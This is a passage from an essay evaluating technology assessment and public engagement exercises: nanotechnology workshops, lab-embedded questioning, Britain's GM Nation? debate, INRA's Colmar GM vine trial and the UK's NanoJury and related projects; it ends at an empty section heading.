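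A week earlier they had received a document with an analysis of the field, a list of dilemmas and three scenarios. In one scenario, a consortium of researchers makes small improvements to familiar carriers, hoping that clinical results will win over investors. A rival consortium thinks a big step is needed and works on combining diagnosis with treatment. Public concern about nanoparticles, and the gap between what doctors can diagnose and what they can treat, affect the outcome more than technical achievement does, and the rival consortium disbands.

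Another scenario follows a broad platform of researchers, clinicians and companies. Its members cannot agree on how to coordinate, so they narrow their work to a few carriers and propose stage gates, where a project continues only if it meets conditions set in advance. Critics complain that the gates exclude uncertain technologies that might have led to breakthroughs.

In the last scenario, patient organisations, research institutes and firms form an alliance to create demand for cancer drugs with fewer side effects. The aim is so broad that it attracts many solutions that do not use nanotechnology. The first clinical evidence then suggests that different cancers need different carriers, each with a small market. Disappointed patient groups press for treatments for their own diseases, and the alliance loses momentum.

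The workshop lasted half a day, and nobody was allowed to reveal afterwards who had said what. It began with a dispute over whether nanoparticles raised special safety problems. A supplier of delivery systems asked why they should be harder to assess than ordinary drug molecules. The government participant replied that scientists already knew some patterns in how ordinary chemicals behave, but that nanoparticles were "a totally different story".

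But the government participant also thought the researchers were worrying too much about the word "nano", which several of them feared would provoke the kind of public hostility that genetically modified crops had met. The participant pointed out that doctors control patients' exposure to medicines, that drug registration includes toxicity checks and that regulators had years of experience with liposomes. Someone who had dealt with regulators was less confident and wondered whether the existing checks were adequate even for liposomes.

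Participants spent most of the remaining time discussing clinical evidence. The researchers said that large companies were waiting for proof that the carriers helped patients. When the government participant asked whether companies needed clinical trials before they would invest, several people said yes. One researcher believed that nobody could dismiss the technology if its clinical value was convincing. Enactors usually reason this way. Another participant responded as a selector would, saying that health insurers might still refuse to pay for expensive treatments.

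Several participants wanted to revive drugs that companies had abandoned because of side effects, using the new carriers to keep the drugs away from healthy tissue. A researcher said his side had already tried this many times. The work had succeeded in preclinical tests, but large companies dropped it because it was laborious and costly and did not fit their strategy of seeking blockbuster drugs. The moderator then raised the scenario about patient organisations. The researchers thought it was too early to involve these organisations, since the evidence was thin and hopes might rise too high. A participant from outside the drug business warned that biotechnology companies had made the same mistake by telling civil society groups too little and leaving them to guess. One of the researchers agreed that the question needed an answer but considered it off topic.

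By the end, the participants were enthusiastic about developing one exemplary product to convince the rest of the industry. Te Kulve does not report that anyone later developed one. In an interview afterwards, the supplier said the discussion of safety had helped his firm assess its sales forecasts, because doubts about regulation could delay his customers' products. Another participant valued the chance to discuss problems of the whole sector, which people rarely do in their daily work.

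These gains are real but small compared with the problem te Kulve had diagnosed. Participants believed that large drug companies were waiting for clinical evidence, but no large drug company was there to say what evidence would persuade it. Te Kulve reasonably treats the refusals to attend as evidence of how hard coordination would be. They also suggest that a voluntary workshop is least likely to attract the actors who benefit most from waiting.

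### Van Merkerk's three steps

Van Merkerk had tested a more elaborate version a few years earlier, on lab-on-a-chip devices for medical diagnosis. He first sent participants two three-page texts, one on the history of the field and one on its science, so that doctors and insurers could talk to engineers on more equal terms. He then interviewed each participant for an hour or two and helped them build their own scenario. The resulting 54 scenarios covered technical, economic, political and cultural developments. Finally, each participant attended one of four afternoon workshops, where the group discussed the technology's future, typed in ideas for applications, and scored their favourites from zero to ten for feasibility and desirability.

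Two of the four workshops included only insiders, mainly scientists and companies, and the other two added outsiders such as health professionals, policymakers and an insurer. Within each pair, one workshop opened with participants presenting their scenarios, and the other with a vote on issues on which the scenarios differed. About 90% of those invited came. Van Merkerk thought this was partly because he had already visited them and they felt committed to the project.

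He telephoned the participants two months later. About 85% had changed their scenarios, at least in detail, and 75% said they now took more actors or considerations into account in their work. About half looked at collaboration differently, often intending to work with a wider range of partners, but hardly anyone had done anything new. A few had arranged meetings or developed an idea within their own organisation. No insider had started anything with an outsider.

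Immediately after the workshops, 98% of the participants wanted follow-up activities and more than 70% expected an effect on their work. One scientist remembered taking the train home full of plans for new research proposals, none of which he had written. Van Merkerk suggests that people faced their usual daily constraints again once they returned to work. He adds that some had to wait for a new project before they could change anything, and that people from different professions influence one another's ideas more readily than one another's practical decisions.

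The evaluation is unusually careful for this literature, but its figures call for some caution. Van Merkerk was assessing his own method and relied mainly on what participants told him. He compared the four workshops with one another but not with a group who had attended none. Three of his six indicators are based on Johan Schot's criteria of anticipation, reflexivity and learning, and some of the results overlap. The 75% figure comes from one question but counts as both changed opinions and reflection, and the 85% figure counts as both knowledge and factual learning. Scores for anticipation were close to zero. His measure was narrow, since he looked only for long-term considerations in the changes people made to their scenarios, but a method for looking ahead should probably have done better.

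Van Merkerk and Smits (2008), in *Tailoring CTA for emerging technologies*, presented the approach as a way to bypass the control dilemma, but the results do not fully support this. Participants learned about one another while the technology was still open to change, but they did not use the opportunity to change it in the two months that van Merkerk measured.

The comparison between workshops is more useful to other organisers. When scientists and companies met alone, they could only guess what an insurer or a doctor would do, and often could not settle the question. In the mixed groups, the insurer or doctor could answer, and the discussion moved on. Van Merkerk recommended mixed groups that start from disputed issues, because participants who presented their own scenarios were more likely to meet opposition. His finding explains some of the difficulty in the drug delivery workshop, where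 people spent much of the afternoon describing what absent companies thought.

More than a year after the workshops, van Merkerk spoke to Albert van den Berg, a professor of lab-on-a-chip technology at the University of Twente. Van den Berg said he now better understood the reasons, besides technology and money, that some innovations fail. A company that had grown out of his group was working with a health insurer, although van Merkerk notes that this did not result directly from the workshop.

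### Questioning decisions in the laboratory

If researchers' good intentions fade after a workshop, an analyst could try working alongside them in the laboratory. Erik Fisher developed a method for this over 33 months with a thermal engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. A 2003 American law had called for nanotechnology programmes to integrate social considerations into research, and Fisher wanted to find out how a laboratory could do it. He later led Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), a project at Arizona State University that placed ten doctoral students from the social sciences and humanities in laboratories around the world.

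Stavrianakis, one of the ten visiting researchers, describes the method in *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)*. The researcher carries a sheet of paper with four boxes, for the opportunity (a situation that calls for a decision), the considerations that bear on it, the alternatives available and the outcome. The researcher and a scientist fill in the sheet together and return to it as the work continues. The aim is to bring out choices the scientist makes without noticing, when the project has funding but its details are still flexible.

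Fisher trained his students with an example from Colorado. A doctoral researcher remarked that one of his experimental materials was "messy". His laboratory director had designed the experiment around only that material. Fisher began asking what was wrong with it and what else might work, and they went through the considerations one by one. After a few weeks they settled on an alternative that worked better in the experiment and was better for the environment. The change led to a new line of research for the whole laboratory.

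Fisher could document such changes because he was there before, during and after them. STIR's investigators also observed how a laboratory made decisions, shared their observations with the scientists, and then continued to watch. This provides better evidence than a telephone interview because the observer sees what people do as well as hearing what they say. In the Colorado case, the original plan named a single material, which makes it less likely that the switch was already under way. But Fisher asked the questions, recorded the results and reported them himself, and nobody can know whether the researcher would have looked for another material anyway because the first was messy.

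The larger project does not settle the matter. *STIR*, Fisher and Guston's (2012) annual report to the US National Science Foundation, describes 20 studies, with each student working in two comparable laboratories in different places. The questioning took place in both, so neither could show what would have happened without it. Much of the learning in the report consists of scientists changing how they describe their work. They often began by denying that they made decisions. At the end of one session, a researcher in a genetics laboratory conceded, "I guess this really is a decision!" A laboratory director told another student, half jokingly, "you make us think about things we are not supposed to think about."

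Stavrianakis was less satisfied with the collaboration. Fisher wanted to disprove the idea that social scientists slow research down, so the method had to be tolerable to the laboratory. It also started from whatever the scientists already considered relevant. Stavrianakis argues that this left scientists reflecting within their own professional norms and gave the visiting anthropologist no way to raise a problem they might share. A biologist he met in Basel told him about scientists who had engineered a pig to glow. The biologist said they had done it because they could and because it was fun, and that he himself needed no further justification.

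The criticism concerns a limit that Fisher had largely accepted to gain access to laboratories. His questions can improve the choice of a material, but a doctoral student has no power over whether the research takes place, who funds it or who owns the results. Even small choices take time to examine. NanoNextNL, the Dutch programme that followed NanoNed, required its researchers to consider the risks and social aspects of their work. Schulze Greiving reports in *A Toolbox to Support Responsible Research and Innovation at the Lab Floor* that technical doctoral students had little time for activities outside their core work.

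### Do scenarios have to be right?

The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued at an OECD workshop in Tokyo in 2000 that nobody can predict an emerging technology, and concluded that people might as well give up trying to assess future impacts. Rip has replied that there is still something to study, because present commitments make some futures easier to reach than others. He adds that an anticipation can guide action without being correct. If people foresee a harm and prevent it, the forecast turns out wrong but has still been useful.

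That is a good answer to Rosenberg, but it changes what CTA's practitioners need to prove. If a scenario does not have to come true, they need to show that people make better decisions after discussing it, and the evidence for this is weak. Te Kulve writes that it is hard to tell whether the insights make a difference, partly because participants may have little room to act on them. Van Merkerk's systematic evidence stops at two months. Neither followed a product to market to see whether a workshop had altered it.

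The philosopher Alfred Nordmann goes further than Rosenberg and questions whether good governance needs claims about the future at all. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he agrees that people should prepare for the unexpected. Firefighters train for an aeroplane crashing into a nuclear power station, and learner drivers expect a child to follow a ball into the road. They can prepare for these events because similar things have happened before. Nordmann calls this kind of future trivial, meaning that it is a later moment in the world as we know it. Rising sea levels are also part of a trivial future, since the rise is already under way.

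A non-trivial future is a world that new technology has transformed. Nordmann's example is a society in which machines can read minds. To work out what this would do to privacy, assessors need to know about scientific breakthroughs that have not happened. They also need to know how people will have changed by then, because those who grow up with a technology adjust their values to it. Nordmann thinks that judging that world by present values is paternalistic, and that trying to foresee it encourages the illusion that someone can control history. The attempt can also distract policymakers and assessors, who he thinks overlooked fracking, an old idea, because they expected future energy to come from the latest science.

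Nordmann would keep scenarios but treat them as proposals for other ways of living, and ask whether people want them, not how likely they are. He argues that calling a scenario a possible future gives it a privileged status and leaves people only to prepare for it or try to stop it. David Guston, Fisher's colleague at Arizona State, disagrees and warns against the "ethical ostrich" who ignores the future to concentrate on the present and may help present injustices to continue. Nordmann thinks that people who speculate about what is coming are conceding that technology will decide it for them, but Guston thinks they are exercising their freedom.

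Nordmann's argument is strong against forecasts of mind-reading machines but much weaker against te Kulve's scenarios. Those scenarios describe things that already exist, such as consortia whose members fall out, critics of stage gates, and patient groups with competing interests. They mostly concern what Nordmann would call the trivial future. He suggests judging the prospects of targeted drug delivery by the history of earlier attempts to design drugs rationally. The workshop got some of that history from the researcher who had tried to revive abandoned drugs and could explain why the companies had lost interest.

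## Consulting the public on genetically modified crops in Britain and France

Some researchers at the drug delivery workshop were nervous because they had seen what happened to genetically modified (GM) crops. Companies had spent years developing these crops before many Europeans noticed them, and in the late 1990s shoppers, supermarkets and campaigners turned against them. Officials then consulted people outside science. In 2003 Britain held a national debate on whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially. In France the national agricultural research institute, INRA, asked fourteen people about a single experiment on vines, and later let a local committee help redesign the experiment.

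### How the British dispute grew

British shoppers were willing to buy GM food at first. From early 1996, two supermarket chains offered a clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes, which was cheaper than the ordinary kind and sold well. Later that year, GM soya began to arrive from America mixed with ordinary beans, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained it. *Democratic technologies?* (Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday, 2007) traces the controversy to these imports. They began only months after the government's announcement about BSE, when public trust in ministers' assurances about food was low.

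In *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005) also mention a public quarrel among scientists in 1998 and 1999. It began when the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his experiments. Retailers withdrew the tomato purée, and surveys found that opposition to GM food was nearing a peak in many European countries.

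The crops closest to sale in Britain were maize, beet and oilseed rape that could survive a powerful weedkiller, so a farmer could spray the whole field and kill everything except the crop. English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, worried about the effect on farmland plants and animals, and in 1998 the government agreed to run large trials on working farms. Campaigners attacked some of the sites to destroy the plants, and the police made arrests.

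The trials fitted the way regulators already saw the problem. Under European rules, officials assessed each GM crop separately for risks to human health and the environment. This gives companies a test they can plan for and makes it harder for a government to refuse a product just because it is unpopular. But many people had objections that no such test covers, such as the objection that a few companies would control the seed supply. Levidow (2007), in *European Public Participation as Risk Governance*, argues that European governments turned questions about who controls farming into questions about regulation, even in exercises meant to give the public a say.

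The Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, an advisory body with members from different sides of the dispute, wanted to discuss the wider questions too. In 2001 it recommended a public debate before any decision on commercial growing. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, agreed the next year. She also commissioned a review of the science and a study of the costs and benefits, to run alongside the debate.

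### GM Nation?

An independent board ran the debate, which it called GM Nation?, and a government agency did most of the organising. The government first offered £250,000 and later raised this to about £500,000, which was not much for consulting a country of nearly 60 million people. The board could not afford an evaluation, but a team of academics that included Tom Horlick-Jones and Gene Rowe did one unpaid.

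The board began in November 2002 with nine workshops of 16 to 20 people each. Eight were made up of people who had not been involved in the issue, and the board meant to build the debate around the questions they raised. The main debate ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. Anyone could attend the open meetings. Six large ones drew about 1,000 people, councils and other big organisations hosted about 40 more, and local groups held an estimated 600. The organisers put the total attendance at 20,000. They also received 36,553 responses to a 13-question survey of attitudes to GM, about half on paper and half through the debate's website.

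Open meetings attract people who already care about a subject. To find out what others thought, the organisers recruited 77 people, chosen to reflect a cross-section of the population, for ten closed discussion groups. Each group met twice. In the two weeks between meetings, the members researched the subject on their own and kept diaries of what they read, heard and thought. They filled in the questionnaire at the start and again at the beginning of the second meeting.

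The board reported seven key messages in September 2003, which FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) summarised for the food trade. The first was that people were generally uneasy about GM. They also mistrusted the government and multinational companies and wanted more information and research, and few supported growing the crops commercially any time soon. Of those who returned the questionnaire, 54% never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, according to the campaign site GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops* (2003).

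Another message was that people's attitudes hardened as they engaged more with the subject, the opposite of what the deficit model predicts. In a fair summary to parliament, Beckett later said that people who were already engaged were much more hostile (Hansard, 2004). The others, she said, were more open-minded and eager to know more but still very cautious, and their hostility seemed to deepen as they learned.

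The board called the closed groups a control, and used them to argue that the general public was not "a completely different audience" from an activist minority. Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend disputed this in a letter to *Nature*. The groups were a weak control because seventy-seven people are too few to measure national opinion, and because all of them had both read about GM and discussed it, so nobody could tell whether the reading or the discussion had changed their minds.

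The evaluators made a better comparison by commissioning a survey that put the same questions to a representative national sample. They found that participants in the debate were more negative about GM food than the public, or at least less positive. The public was probably uneasy, but less so than the 36,553 responses suggest. Politicians ignored this difference when it suited them. John Whittingdale, the Conservative spokesman, told the Commons in March 2004 that the debate had shown 90% of the public to be against commercial growing.

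### What the evaluators found

Horlick-Jones, Rowe and their colleagues judged the debate by the board's own aims, by what participants said was good or bad about it, and by a published list of criteria such as independence, representativeness and influence. People who went to the large meetings mostly enjoyed them and thought the organisers had been fair. But many complained that they could not have a proper argument about GM because almost everyone there opposed it.

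Much of the rest went wrong because the organisers were short of time. The evaluators received the board's final objectives only after the first workshop, and found most of them too vague to measure. The organisers lost track of the local meetings, and at one stage a pressure group's website had the most up-to-date list. They never heard about many of these meetings, so nothing said there could affect the final report, which the board had to deliver ten weeks after the debate ended. People also debated the crops without the evidence that the government would use to decide on them, because the science review came out three days after the debate finished and the results of the farm trials came out in October.

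Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues (2006), in *On evaluating the GM Nation?*, judged the debate innovative but flawed in design and execution, and blamed political pressure and a lack of time, money and expertise. A Commons committee called it "an opportunity missed" and said the government had underfunded it, according to GMWatch's *Government face GM debate criticism* (2003). The debate's most serious failing was its lack of influence, as Rowe and colleagues could find no clear sign that the results had affected later policy.

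### The decision of March 2004

Beckett announced on 9 March 2004 that Britain would oppose the GM beet and oilseed rape because of the trial results. It would agree in principle to one GM maize, Bayer's Chardon LL, which had done less harm to wildlife in the trials than conventional maize. Whittingdale objected that the comparison was unfair because it relied on conventional maize treated with atrazine, a weedkiller so harsh that the European Union was phasing it out. Britain's agreement was conditional on farmers managing the maize as in the trials and on Bayer monitoring how the end of atrazine changed weedkiller use on conventional maize. Beckett also said that the GM industry would have to pay for any scheme to compensate neighbouring farmers who lost money.

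When Whittingdale asked what the point of the debate had been, Beckett replied that the advisory commission had wanted to explore the range of people's concerns and questions, and had never intended a referendum. That was true, and a government could hardly have bound itself to the views of whoever turned up. But the government had promised to listen without saying what might change its mind, so participants could not tell afterwards whether it had listened. European rules also left ministers little room to refuse a crop just because people did not want it.

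Three weeks later Bayer dropped the maize. Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004) quotes the company's statement that the government had still not spelled out its conditions, and that further delay would make a five-year-old variety unprofitable. No other company had permission to grow GM maize in Britain. Twenty years later British farmers were still growing no GM crops commercially.

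Most participants in GM Nation? thus got what they wanted, but because of Bayer's calculations. The participants' hostility may have helped indirectly. Leaked cabinet minutes show that ministers expected the public to dislike the decision, which may have made them more cautious about the conditions, although Beckett defended the conditions on scientific grounds.

Jasber Singh, who helped to run a later citizens' jury, warns in *The UK Nanojury as 'upstream' public engagement* that consulting the public after a technology is on sale can create an illusion of consent. Nobody could mistake the GM Nation? report for consent, but the consultation still came too late. Companies had already chosen which traits to breed into their crops, so farmers and shoppers who wanted plant breeding to serve some other purpose could only reject the crops on offer.

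### Fourteen people and a vine

INRA consulted people about a much smaller project that could still be changed. Fanleaf virus weakens vines and often kills them, and tiny soil worms called nematodes spread it from root to root. For environmental reasons, the authorities had banned the pesticides that killed the worms. Growers usually graft the variety they want onto the roots of another vine, so scientists tried modifying only this rootstock to resist the virus, leaving the part that bears the grapes unmodified. In a trial that began in Champagne in 1996, the modified rootstocks seemed to delay infection by at least three years, as Lemaire, Moneyron and Masson (2010) report in *"Interactive Technology Assessment" and Beyond*.

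The trial ended suddenly after a satirical weekly, *Le Canard enchaîné*, revealed in December 1999 that the champagne house Moët & Chandon was growing the vines. According to *Debating on scientific and technical choices* (Joly, Marris and Bertrand, 2004), Moët's parent company had them destroyed overnight, and Moët's researchers offered the experimental material to INRA, which had worked on the project. INRA's managers were unsure whether to plant it, and in January 2001 they asked Joly, Marris and Bertrand, social scientists at the institute, to organise a consultation.

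The organisers chose interactive technology assessment, a Dutch method from the 1980s closely related to constructive technology assessment. In this method, a small group of people with different connections to a technology examine a question, reword it if they want to, and advise the organisation that asked it. The organisers interviewed possible members at length and picked people with contrasting views of wine, science and genetic modification. They avoided official representatives, who tend to arrive with positions they cannot change. The group had six people from the wine trade, four researchers and four lay people, and met for seven days between April and September 2002.

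INRA had asked whether it should test the rootstocks in an open field. The group broadened the question to include the symbolic value of wine, how growers work, the economics of the trade and the state of vine research. Its members agreed on most of these issues. They thought modifying the vines used for everyday wine could damage the reputation of fine wine too, because no clear line separates the two markets. They also wanted INRA to develop several ways of fighting vine disease, to suit different kinds of grower.

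The members could not agree on the trial. Some would accept it under strict conditions. Others opposed it under any conditions because they thought it would signal openness to GM vines (Bertrand, Joly and Marris, 2005, *L'expérience française d'évaluation technologique interactive des recherches sur les vignes transgéniques*). Several members later felt that the report made the split look sharper than it was, because the disagreement emerged as they were finishing the report and they had no time left to discuss it.

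INRA's director was free to ignore the group but had promised to explain her decision in public. In January 2003 she announced that, if the government approved, the trial would go ahead for five years at Colmar, in Alsace. INRA would test GM vines only for protection against pests and diseases, and would not develop one for use unless the wine profession clearly asked it to. It would also set up a local committee to discuss the trial's design.

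### Redesigning the experiment

The local committee started work in spring 2003. It included winegrowers, a neighbour of the site, consumer and conservation groups, a farmers' union, officials, local politicians and the scientist in charge. At the first meeting a winegrower asked whether a nematode could pick up a gene from the modified roots and spread it. The scientist replied that this was impossible and that the question made no scientific sense. The president of the Colmar centre, who was chairing, overruled him and said that from then on the committee would listen to every question and try to design research that could answer it.

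The winegrower's question led to the most visible change in the trial. Before planting, the researchers buried a porous membrane under the plot to contain the nematodes and laid out zones of ordinary vines around the infected soil to detect any that escaped. They also developed a way to identify the virus in a single nematode.

Other changes were meant to protect the image of Alsace wine. Growers refused to have the trial on land inside the official vineyard area, so INRA used its own site and brought in infected soil from a vineyard whose owner was willing to admit that his vines had the disease. The committee chose a grape nobody grows in Alsace, with leaves so downy that they look white in the sun, so that visitors would not mistake the plot for a local vineyard. It also had the flowers removed from all 1,588 vines, although only 70 had modified rootstocks and none would have produced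 modified flowers. The scientists found that these choices made it harder to build on the earlier results from Champagne.

Bertrand and colleagues report that the committee proposed more than half of the experiments in the final application. Its members also pressed INRA to study whether anything passed from the rootstock to the grafted vine. In 2009 they started a project on controlling the virus by leaving land fallow, and organic growers asked to join it. Preliminary results suggested that some plants these growers had long used against the disease helped the worms or the virus to spread.

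This affected research much more than the nanotechnology workshops did. INRA owned the experiment and could change it, whereas the British government consulted people about crops that belonged to someone else. The committee also worked for seven years, which Lemaire and colleagues admit was expensive.

### The destruction of the vines

The government took a long time to authorise the trial, partly, it seems, because famous estates such as Romanée-Conti and Château Latour were campaigning against GM vines. INRA planted it in September 2005. Four years later a man acting alone sawed the tops off the vines. The committee voted unanimously to continue, and the researchers grafted new tops onto the surviving rootstocks.

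At five in the morning on 15 August 2010, activists from the group Faucheurs volontaires (volunteer reapers) pulled up the vines, and this time the researchers could not save them. Lemaire and colleagues counted 65 people, only one of them a winegrower. Noisette (2010) reports in *FRANCE – Neutralisation de vigne OGM par les Faucheurs Volontaires* that the group saw field trials as the first step towards selling crops that neither the public nor the profession had asked for. The group also called the trial useless because the researchers had removed the flowers, a step the committee had insisted on to reassure people.

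Some objections were more technical. A text in the archives of the French Green party, EELV (2010), cited research on tobacco showing that products of a modified gene can pass from rootstock to graft, and said that INRA's tests were not good enough to rule this out. The committee had raised the same question in 2004 and 2006.

### Who was bound by the agreement?

Campaign groups had criticised the process long before they attacked the vines. In February 2003 several of them called it a programme of opinion manipulation, and some described the fourteen members as an alibi for a decision INRA had already made. They had grounds for suspicion because of the timing. INRA received the group's report on 11 September 2002. Twelve days later its leaders published a newspaper article headed "Yes to GMOs in the fields", four months before they announced their decision. *Lettre ouverte à l'INRA* (2002),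 an open letter on the campaign site Inf'OGM, said the institute could no longer claim to be a neutral source of expertise.

The critics had a good case on whether to hold the trial, since the group was divided and INRA went ahead. Their case was weaker on the research itself. INRA let a committee rewrite the experiment and promised not to develop a GM vine without the profession's consent, neither of which was necessary if it wanted only an alibi. Lemaire and colleagues, who tell the story from INRA's side, say that most committee members opposed GM organisms throughout but still worked well together. The members were asked to agree only on how to run and monitor this trial, not on GM itself.

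In a less partisan reading, Marris, Joly and Rip argue in *Interactive Technology Assessment in the Real World* (2008) that people usually study such exercises as if they took place in isolation. At Colmar, the group and the conflict outside influenced each other, and the exercise became another part of the fight over GM. This explains why the fourteen members could learn a great deal from one another while the national argument carried on almost unaffected. The organisers had included an independent evaluation and published everything, but the campaigners were not impressed.

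The local committee could reasonably decide how to contain the worms and whether to remove the flowers, because the people most exposed to these risks sat on it or were represented. It could not decide whether GM vines had any place in French wine, because growers in Burgundy and Bordeaux had as much at stake in that question as growers in Alsace. For someone who rejects GM vines altogether, a safer and better-designed trial may be worse than a careless one, because it makes the next trial easier to approve.

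Choosing members who did not represent organisations made it easier for them to think aloud, but it also meant that no organisation had to defend their conclusions. Giving an organisation a seat did not guarantee its support either. When INRA announced the trial, the Confédération paysanne, the farmers' union on the local committee, had protested against it in a statement from its national press office (Confédération paysanne, 2003).

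Bertrand and colleagues suggest that a body with no stake in the outcome, such as the Danish Board of Technology, could run these exercises more credibly. They add that the research institute might then feel less need to change. Britain had tried something similar with the GM Nation? debate. Participants trusted its independent organisers, but the government made little use of the results.

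## Early public engagement on nanotechnology in Britain

In the GM Nation? debate, the public discussed crops that companies had already developed. The following year, Wilsdon and Willis (2004), writing for the London think tank Demos, argued in *See-through science* that the public should be involved much sooner. They accepted that debates about risk matter, but thought people also wanted to know who owns a new technology, who benefits from it and what it is for. By the time a product is nearly ready for sale, its makers have usually settled these questions, and a regulator can only ask whether it is safe.

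In *Small talk*, a 2005 openDemocracy article, James Wilsdon wrote that the dialogues British institutions had held since 2000 mostly dealt with particular risks at particular stages of development. He hoped that a new phase was beginning, in which people would discuss the purposes of research while funders could still change them. He wanted scientists to examine those purposes too. He complained that doctoral students in science at many top universities had to take courses on attracting venture capital but learned nothing about the social effects of technology.

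Nanotechnology was the obvious place to try upstream engagement. In 2002 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign group that had fought GM crops, called for a moratorium on manufactured nanoparticles, and the next year the Prince of Wales also drew attention to the subject. The government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. In *Moving engagement “upstream”?*, Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon (2007) describe an inquiry that was unusually open for the two academies. The working group included people from social science, ethics, consumer protection and the environmental movement, and the academies commissioned a public survey and two workshops with lay people.

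In their July 2004 report, the academies considered nanotechnology still at an early stage because funders had yet to make most of the important investment decisions, its social effects were uncertain, and few people had an opinion of it. They recommended a public debate about which lines of research were desirable and who should benefit from public spending on them, "before deeply entrenched or polarised positions appear".

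In its ten-year science strategy, also published in 2004, the government promised to move debate upstream too, but for a different reason. Ministers did not want new technologies to be "held back by public scepticism". When they replied to the academies in 2005, they said dialogue would be crucial in "securing a future for nanotechnologies", which suggests they had already decided that nanotechnology should have a future. Wilsdon objected that some people saw engagement as a medicine they could take early and then forget about. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon warned that officials might replace the deficit model with a new version, in which they blamed opposition on too little engagement instead of too little knowledge.

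### NanoJury UK

The first British citizens' jury on nanotechnology was the idea of Doug Parr of Greenpeace and Mark Welland, a materials scientist at Cambridge University's Nanoscience Centre. The *Guardian* was the media partner, and a research centre at Newcastle University ran the sessions in 2005. In *NanoJury UK*, an essay on the results, Parr explained that he started the jury because he thought arguments about risk had drowned out the wider issues in the GM debate, and because he wanted outsiders to have some influence before governments and companies had committed themselves.

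The organisers recruited jurors in Calderdale, the part of West Yorkshire around Halifax. They wrote to people on the electoral register and asked youth and community workers to suggest others, because they wanted people whose views officials rarely hear. Gavelin and colleagues put the number of jurors at sixteen, Wilsdon at twenty and Singh at twenty-five.

The jurors chose the subject for the first half of the process, and spent eight evenings discussing young people, exclusion and crime. They helped find witnesses, including youth workers, drug rehabilitation workers and senior police officers. According to Singh, who worked on the project, many community workers in Britain had become reluctant to join consultations because officials rarely acted on the results. The Newcastle team therefore wanted to begin with something that mattered to the participants.

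The jurors then spent ten evenings on nanotechnology. This time a panel representing different interests, rather than the jurors, chose the six witnesses, who came from universities, industry and campaign groups. A second panel, made up of scientists, checked that the evidence was accurate and balanced. Each witness spoke for up to fifteen minutes and clarified anything the jurors had not understood. The witness then left the room while the jurors worked in small groups with a facilitator to decide what to ask, and returned to take their questions. The break gave the jurors, who were not used to questioning experts, time to compare notes first.

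In the last few sessions the jurors wrote recommendations and recorded how much support each one had. They agreed unanimously on several of them:

- The government should spend public money on technologies that help with long-term problems such as health and the environment, and be more open about where the money goes.
- Manufacturers should label nanoparticles in plain English, and test them for safety as if they were new substances.
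- A committee of lay people and representatives of many kinds of organisation should decide when to hold further juries on publicly funded research. For private research, a jury should consider the ethical and social effects of possible products at the outset.

The jurors also made fourteen recommendations that only a minority supported. A few of the majority recommendations went well beyond science policy. In one, most jurors said that nanotechnology would be good only if it gave people more leisure time, including time with their families.

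Parr conceded that a reader might see all this as "a mixture of the obvious and the implausible". But he pointed out that the request for openness had revealed that neither the jurors nor any member of the oversight panel could say how much Britain was spending on nanotechnology, or on what. Taxpayers can hardly debate the purposes of research if even specialists do not know which research public money supports.

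A few of the jurors presented the recommendations to scientists, officials and journalists in London in September 2005. Officials promised a reply, "in the short term" according to Singh, but it had not arrived when Gavelin and colleagues published their review in the summer of 2007.

### Six projects and one formal reply

*Democratic technologies?* was the final report of the Nanotechnology Engagement Group. Involve, an organisation that promotes public participation, set up the group in 2005 with the government's science office and the University of Cambridge to learn from the first British projects that engaged the public on nanotechnology. The group studied six of these projects.

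| Project | What it involved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| NanoJury UK | A citizens' jury in West Yorkshire | £45,000 in cash, plus unpaid staff time |
| Small Talk | Twenty talks and discussions, attended by more than 1,200 people | £49,900 |
| Nanodialogues | Four experiments, with the Environment Agency, two research councils, the charity Practical Action in Zimbabwe, and Unilever | £210,000 |
| Nanotechnology, Risk and Sustainability | Five focus groups that each met twice, then a day for some of their members with scientists | £226,000 |
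| Citizen Science @ Bristol | Events for school students, including a day for 100 sixth-formers | Not available |
| Democs | A card game that lets small groups discuss policy without a facilitator | At least £10,000 to £20,000 to develop a game |

Participants reached similar views, although the methods varied so much. They were enthusiastic about medical and environmental uses of nanotechnology. They seemed to worry as much about whether government and industry could deal with the risks as about the risks themselves, and they wanted to know who would benefit. Small Talk's audiences were rather more favourable than the others, probably because many regularly went to science lectures and some had paid to attend. Two of the other projects paid participants and did not tell them the subject until they arrived.

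Gavelin and colleagues credited the projects mainly with changing the people who took part. Ten of the eleven lay participants they interviewed found taking part worthwhile, as did seven of the eight scientists. Nearly half of the scientists were surprised that lay people could discuss the subject at all. The interviewees were a small group of volunteers, so the figures may overstate the projects' success. A more definite effect came from a meeting between scientists and focus group members, where a woman asked whether she should use sunscreen containing nanoparticles on her children. None of the scientists could tell her, and one of them later applied for a grant to study how cells respond to nanoparticles.

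The projects had much less effect on policy. Three of them aimed to inform it, and all three reported to government bodies, but only the Environment Agency had replied formally by the time of the review. The agency had taken part in the Nanodialogues. Its *A people's inquiry on nanotechnology* explains that these tested whether early engagement was useful in four settings. Thirteen residents of east London spent three workshops considering whether to use nanoparticles to clean up contaminated land. They recommended waiting until more was known about the long-term effects. The agency observed that their discussion closely matched the discussion among British scientists.

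Gavelin and colleagues put some of the blame on government. Officials had little time for the projects, often assumed that reading the final report would be enough, and were then disappointed when it lacked firm evidence about public opinion. The recommendations were also hard to use. Only one of the east London group's twelve recommendations was specifically about cleaning up land, the subject the group had met to discuss. Most were about openness, monitoring and education, which no single department could deal with.

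The reviewers argued that looking for a direct link between a recommendation and a decision was too narrow, since engagement usually works more gradually, by changing how scientists and officials think. This may be true, but it would be very hard to disprove, and it did not satisfy the participants, who had expected somebody to use their findings. One of them said it would still be a success if officials came back and said they had listened but disagreed. Most of the projects had so far failed even this more modest test.

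### The healthcare dialogue of 2008

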